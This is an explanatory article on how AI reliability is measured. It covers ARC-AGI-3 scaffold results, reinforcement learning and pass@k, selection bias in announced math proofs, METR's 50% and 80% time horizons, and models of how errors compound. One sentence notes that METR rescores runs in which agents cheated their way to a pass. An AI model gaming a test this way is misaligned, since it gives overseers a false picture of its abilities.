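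OpenAI's published figures are the maximum across effort settings, which control how much the model thinks. The non-profit ARC Prize published results for every setting, and they show how much the setting matters. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two scaffolds. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's tools for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compact long histories.

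| Effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's context tools |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The six scores with OpenAI's tools average 98.3%, so reporting the best one adds only 1.6 points. These runs are almost repeated trials of the same test, so their close agreement is good evidence that Astra is reliable at these games. The scaffold matters far more than the choice of run, since the same model never gets above 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

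The human standard is also modest. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At maximum effort with OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The test doesn't compare Astra with the best players.

On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%, so it solved fewer tasks in four attempts than Astra did in one. With three more attempts, Astra therefore solved about 93% of the tasks it had failed at first, while Sol solved only about 29% of those it had failed.

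### Training on checked answers

Part of such progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which uses the verifier during training instead of when the model is in use. For each training problem, the model writes a group of attempts, perhaps 16. Software checks them and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in 16 is right, the average is about 0.06, so the right attempt ends up at +0.94 and each wrong one at −0.06. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

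After many rounds, an approach that used to work once in 16 tries may work almost every time. The model's pass@1 is then about as high as its pass@16 used to be, so the user no longer needs 16 attempts or a way to check them.

The method depends on occasional success. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. About 15% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1%, but only about 0.16% do when it is 0.01%. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do occasionally.

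Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that reinforcement learning mostly didn't extend reasoning capacity beyond that of the base model. They compared base models with trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training mainly taught the models to choose well among methods they already had, while reducing the range of methods they tried.

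One objection is that large k rewards guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every k tested. This result depends on how well the second model judges reasoning.

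For *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for longer, with more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, coverage at large k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

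In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of new ability. They built families of programming puzzles that the starting model never solved in repeated sampling, so they began by rewarding programs that passed some of the tests. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost 100%. The puzzles are artificial, but the experiment shows how partial credit can help a model learn when it has no full successes to learn from.

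Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model could eventually produce nearly any proof. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in two, it has, for practical purposes, created a new ability. If we count only what a model can do in a practical number of attempts, short reinforcement learning on problems it sometimes solves mainly makes it more consistent, while longer training, especially with partial credit, can extend what it can do.

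Astra's FrontierMath score is consistent with extension, since the pooled 2025 models left 43% of the benchmark unsolved after 127 runs. But OpenAI also changed how it pre-trained Astra, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed matters most to people who have a strong verifier, because they need only one success and benefit from varied attempts. In the Navier–Stokes search, OpenAI's staff encouraged groups of agents to explore different approaches.

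### From a famous result to a success rate

When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, the public hears about that problem because the model solved it. Suppose a company tries 1,000 open problems once each, and the model has a 0.5% chance of solving each one. It would solve about five, and each could make headlines, but a second attempt at any of them would still fail 99.5% of the time. The announcement shows that the model can succeed with that scaffold and budget. To estimate how often it succeeds, outsiders also need to know how many attempts failed.

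In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found the disproof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and outside mathematicians checked it. OpenAI then measured how often its models could solve the problem with varying amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports from the company's chart that the model succeeded only half the time, even with the largest token budget. That rate is poor for anyone who can't tell a correct proof from a wrong one, but it is too high for the original proof to have been a fluke. At least one attempt would succeed 75% of the time with two tries and 97% of the time with five.

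In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find ten more solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took this as the price per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. Whether the figure is per problem or for all ten, it covers only the solved problems.

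The October release gives a better idea of how often the model fails. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That makes them closer to ordinary attempts than the Navier–Stokes proof was. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of thinking for each result it published.

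Solving 6% of 4,000 open research problems is far beyond what any mathematician could do. But most of the problems went unsolved, and the model's work on those wasn't made public. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the published proofs because of errors and repaired 14 others. Only 42% of the published proofs came with a complete Lean proof, so readers had to rely on slower checks by people or other models for the rest.

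## The length of task that agents complete at 50% and 80% reliability

METR studies how agents' reliability changes as tasks get longer, using tasks that people can also do. It rates each task by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Success rates on open problems can't show how reliability changes with task length, because nobody knows how long a mathematician would need to solve them.

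### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the method in use for most of 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Software scores each attempt as pass or fail.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time.

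Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated its way to a pass, and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are (h / t)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. METR writes an equivalent equation using the logarithms of t and h.

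METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the groups of similar tasks, the tasks and the runs at random, and refitting the curve each time.

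A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without a long horizon. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 had worked for over seven hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at about an hour and a half.

METR does not count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

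### From seven months per doubling to less than four

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks, and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 165 under the old version.

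Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. When METR re-estimated the horizons of the same models, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper.

In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. Both numbers were slightly wrong because the software that fitted the curves penalized large values of β, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. When METR removed the penalty on March 3, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose to about 70 minutes.

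Even the corrected value is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally but was still surprised by the result. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached half that by February.

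Opus 4.6's horizon was hard to measure because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as ones it usually solves, and it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

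METR published its next update on November 20 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

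A 40-hour work week is about 3.3 times the horizon of Opus 4.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow that much in a little over six months. This pace is a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3 times a year at the original doubling time of seven months. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also inferred tenfold annual growth from METR's numbers. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. As of November, growth had not slowed.

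### The gap between the two horizons

Agents complete tasks a work week long only half the time. Most employers would want a higher success rate, but the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are several times shorter.

The table gives estimates for five models. The 80% values for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that relayed METR's results when GPT-5 came out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the values that METR reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2026. The interval beside them comes from an earlier fit, which gave an estimate of 56 minutes.

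| Model | Task suite and fit | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1, before the March fix | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | 37 s | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0, as of March 2026 | 55 min (28–94 min) | 20 min | 3 |
| o3 | 1.0, before the fix | 1 h 32 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0, before the fix | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 5 |
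| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1, corrected | 12 h (5.3–66 h; unreliable above 16 h) | about 70 min | 10 |

The gap is unusually large for Opus 4.6. It was even larger in the first estimates, which put the length of task the model completes at 50% reliability at 14 times the length at 80%. If the gap really is widening, models' ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving much faster than their ability to complete them reliably.

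The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope, β. A β of 1 gives a ratio of 4, and a β of 0.6 gives about 10. Whether the gap has widened therefore depends on whether the curve for newer models is really shallower or METR's fit only makes it look that way.

One reason for doubt is that a logistic fit heavily penalizes unexpected failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task and the model fails, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task where the curve predicted 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore outweigh many results on long ones. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, so it predicts more failures on short tasks but also more successes on very long ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could correct the predictions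 for very long tasks.

METR tested how much this matters by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours.

METR also tried using one slope for all models instead of the usual separate slope for each. To compare the two methods, it removed one group of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing group. The shared slope predicted better than separate slopes and every other curve METR tried. If newer models had truly shallower curves, separate slopes should have improved the predictions.

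Other changes to the analysis have a similar effect on the estimates for Opus 4.6. Some of the values below are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 8 |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
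| One slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 5 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | just over 2 h | 4 |

Every change narrows the gap, and three of them bring the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon down to between 4 and 6, about where it was for o3 and GPT-5. Most of the apparent widening probably comes from fitting a steep formula to a model near the edge of the suite, though noise could still hide a small real change. The March correction raised the 80% horizons of older models more than those of recent ones, so the true ratio for GPT-4 was probably below 6.

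### What an 80% horizon means for consistency

An 80% horizon of one hour means that an agent's success rate averages 80% across one-hour tasks. As with benchmark averages, this can combine tasks that the agent always solves with others that it never solves, and the agent's chance of completing most individual one-hour tasks is not 80%.

In METR's data, a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task, as the finding about GPT-5 in an earlier section suggested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirms this for 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If each run had been an independent draw at the success rate that METR's curve predicts, the figure would have been only about 60%.

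A gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would exist even if every agent did the same thing on every run. Some tasks that take humans an hour are much harder for AI than others, and as tasks get longer, the share that is too hard for a given agent rises gradually. The more loosely human time is related to difficulty for AI, the more gradually the success rate falls with task length, and the wider the gap. Better consistency from run to run would help on tasks that an agent solves only sometimes, but to lengthen the 80% horizon substantially, developers mostly have to get models to solve tasks that they now fail every time.

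### Whether higher reliability follows the same trend

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the method, accepts that models improve at a similar rate at 80%, though the task lengths are much shorter.

If all models share one slope, the formula implies that the horizon at each reliability level is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and reaches any given length after a fixed delay. The table shows the result for a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a β of 0.84, the value implied by METR's shared-slope results. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to grow to 40 hours.

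| Success rate | Horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 h | none |
| 80% | 7.7 h | 9 months |
| 90% | 2.9 h | 14 months |
| 95% | 1.2 h | 18 months |
| 99% | 10 min | 28 months |
| 99.9% | 39 s | 43 months |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds half the time at a week's work would succeed 99% of the time at ten minutes of work. The task length at 99% reliability would take a little over two years to grow from ten minutes to a week. These figures are extrapolated from a formula, and METR has not measured task lengths at reliabilities above 80%.

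Whether the 80% horizon has recently grown as fast as the 50% horizon depends on which model the comparison starts from. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 80% horizon grew from 25 to about 70 minutes. It doubled every four months, which is close to the trend at 50%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon grew only by a factor of 3.5, doubling every 6.6 months, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 13, doubling every 3.2 months. All of these comparisons mix results from two task suites.

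The 80% record counts against the forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which progress keeps speeding up. In a reply to tdo's post, another user noted that the scenario put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Two months after that date, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over one hour, and even METR's most favorable alternative analysis would only double that.

The case against a simple delay is much stronger for very high success rates. The logistic curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. METR tried a version of the curve with a ceiling of 99.5%. Under that ceiling, no task is short enough for a model to succeed 99.9% of the time, so there is no 99.9% horizon. The 50% horizon could keep doubling for years without changing this, unless developers also reduced the rate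 of careless failures.

METR got the idea for the ceiling from research showing that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. By this standard, a person whose work is unchecked has no 99.9% horizon either. Organizations that need such reliability get it by having people check the work.

METR's decision not to publish a 99% horizon makes sense. Besides the need for more short tasks and the effect of broken ones, covered in an earlier section, another reason for caution is that the estimate would be extrapolated from a fitted curve rather than observed, so it would depend heavily on the curve's shape. METR also fitted a Cauchy curve, which looks much like the logistic curve in the middle but approaches 100% far more slowly. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the logistic curve would put the 99% horizon at ten minutes,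 while the Cauchy curve would put it at less than a billionth of a second.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also disputes the trend, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

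At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam is comparing different kinds of work. The extrapolated horizons are for benchmark tasks and are converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured directly by METR, while the companies' figures are for their own research work. A large gap between them is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in a real workplace, but weaker evidence about whether the 80% horizon is falling further behind the 50% horizon on the same kind of work.

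### Errors in the human times

All of these horizons are based on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of all tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurements.

METR checked the estimates against measured times where it had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured length, and about 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three. A task listed at 16 hours could easily be a 5-hour task. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately the ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

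To estimate the effect, METR added more random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain. In some of its simulations the added errors had no effect on the 50% horizon, and in others they more than doubled it.

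ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR's average human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for these failures raises the estimated task lengths and increases the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

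Doubling times are much more robust. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that scales all the task lengths equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling times could still be off if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. Their speed would make those tasks look too short, which would understate the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

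### The choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. When it removed the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Almost all of the drop came from five tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every run, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had failed it every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this sort of work, so the result may well be genuine. The horizon estimate is still imprecise, because those five tasks shift it by several hours.

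*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the earlier suite, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of task lengths in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, and their descriptions are public. A developer could train a model on similar exercises and lengthen its horizon without making it better at other long tasks. This could happen without intent to cheat, since OpenAI has said that it works on these skills.

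The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each must be self-contained and automatically scorable, and as Transformer notes, none requires the agent to interact with other agents. METR's human times come from people who were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon refers to what a newly hired expert could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, and the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured against that person.

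### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, they estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of all 26 models, so a task that most models fail counts as hard however long it takes people. They then fitted a flexible curve to see how difficulty rises with human time.

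The difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models rises fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but a typical half-hour task is hardly more difficult than a typical two-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore required much less improvement than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

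The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The new and old curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the figures for Opus 4.6 barely change. The flat stretch also makes the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons harder to interpret. If a model's 50% horizon is a little over 30 minutes, its 80% horizon may be under 2 minutes simply because most tasks between those lengths are similarly difficult.

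METR's chart still seems to be a good record of how fast ability has grown on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are off. In the reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian's models estimate each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled to fit the chart, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did.

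They also warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old suite covers. This affects how to interpret the work-week horizons in METR's November update. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, the increase from 12 hours to 40 required little new ability. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the same increase was a large advance, and the next doubling could take much longer than 3.6 months.

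## How small error rates accumulate over many steps

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

success over n steps = p^n

With a step accuracy of 99%, the agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps, or at about 693 steps if its step accuracy is 99.9%. When the error rate e is small, the 50% point comes after roughly 0.69/e steps, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

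| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases its success rate on a 693-step task from 0.1% to 50%, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps. To complete a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, an agent needs 99.999% accuracy per step.

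### LeCun's argument against token-by-token generation

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta and New York University, argued in a Harvard lecture that language models can't produce long correct answers (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). He defined e as the chance that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, an answer of 69 tokens, or about 50 words, has an even chance of being correct. LeCun called models that write one token at a time "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

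The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out, but it assumes that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he did so in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes.

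A version of the formula without these assumptions holds for any writer, human or machine:

success = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Here each e is the chance that the next token makes a correct answer impossible, given that no earlier token has. LeCun's conclusion follows only if these chances stay above some fixed value. If the first chance is 1% and each later one is half the previous one, the chance of a correct answer is about 98% however long the text gets.

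Most mistakes don't rule out a correct answer. A model that writes a wrong equation in its thinking can fix it a page later and still answer correctly. So e, the chance that a step ruins the final answer, can be far lower than the chance that a step contains a mistake.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a different objection, that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk.

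If key tokens always made up 9% of a text, though, the chance of success would still fall exponentially with length, but 11 times more slowly. The paper's stronger conclusion depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. That may be true of an essay whose argument is settled on the first page, but it is less plausible for a software project, where twice as much work usually involves about twice as many decisions.

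Dependence between errors can also reduce reliability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that after one error, the model bases every later token on a corrupted text (the next section covers experiments on this effect). The paper also counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to the right one, which makes success more likely. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, but it makes no more than two mistakes 92% of the time.

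LeCun's argument has failed as a prediction of what these systems can do. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. A writer who couldn't fix errors would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have a 50% chance of producing such a proof.

### What repairing errors does to the formula

If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes 90% of these errors, 0.1% of its steps end up wrong. It then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an uncorrected error, compared with 69 steps if it fixes none. Fixing 99% of errors would raise the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance to 6,931. Fixing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

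The agent must also avoid "fixing" steps that were right. Suppose its review catches 90% of errors but spoils one correct step in 1,000. The error rate after review is then about 0.2%, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 348 steps without an error, half as many as it could without the false corrections.

Catching a fixed share of errors slows the exponential decline but doesn't end it, because the errors that slip through still accumulate. Miranda proposes testing a more hopeful model, in which the system is either on track or off track and has some chance of getting back on track at every step. If it goes off track with probability e and recovers with probability r, its long-run chance of being on track is:

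r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this is 91%, regardless of the task's length. Lean proofs are close to this case, because the checker rejects invalid steps and the model can retry as often as its budget allows. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer or misread its instructions may not get a second chance. Real tasks probably contain both kinds of error, so the errors that the agent can't notice or undo limit how long a task it can complete.

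For Miranda, the important comparison is therefore between a token-by-token model with a verifier and the same model without one. LeCun proposes replacing this kind of model, but a scaffold that runs tests and returns the results already changes the error rate in the formula.

### Ord's half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, so Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human expert would need. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate leads to exponential decay, as with a radioactive isotope:

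S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and T50, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how an agent can have a one-day horizon even though a two-day task is just two days' work in a row.

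Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so if its hazard rate is constant, that rate is just under 0.1% per minute of human work. Under this assumption, an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one step, six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

The half-life also fixes the horizon at every other success rate p:

horizon at p = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Ord estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be about 22 months, compared with 28 months from METR's logistic curve in the previous section.

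Ord judged that the exponential curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. He called the evidence merely suggestive and noted that people didn't follow the pattern. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. He gave the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4% and people departed from the model much further than he thought.

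### Hamilton's reanalysis

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the overall level of the hazard, and κ sets how it changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls.

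Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. The hazard rate falls by 24% each time the elapsed length doubles at a κ of 0.6, and by 35% at 0.37.

Ord now thinks that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

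The table compares three hypothetical workers with the same 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical model (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

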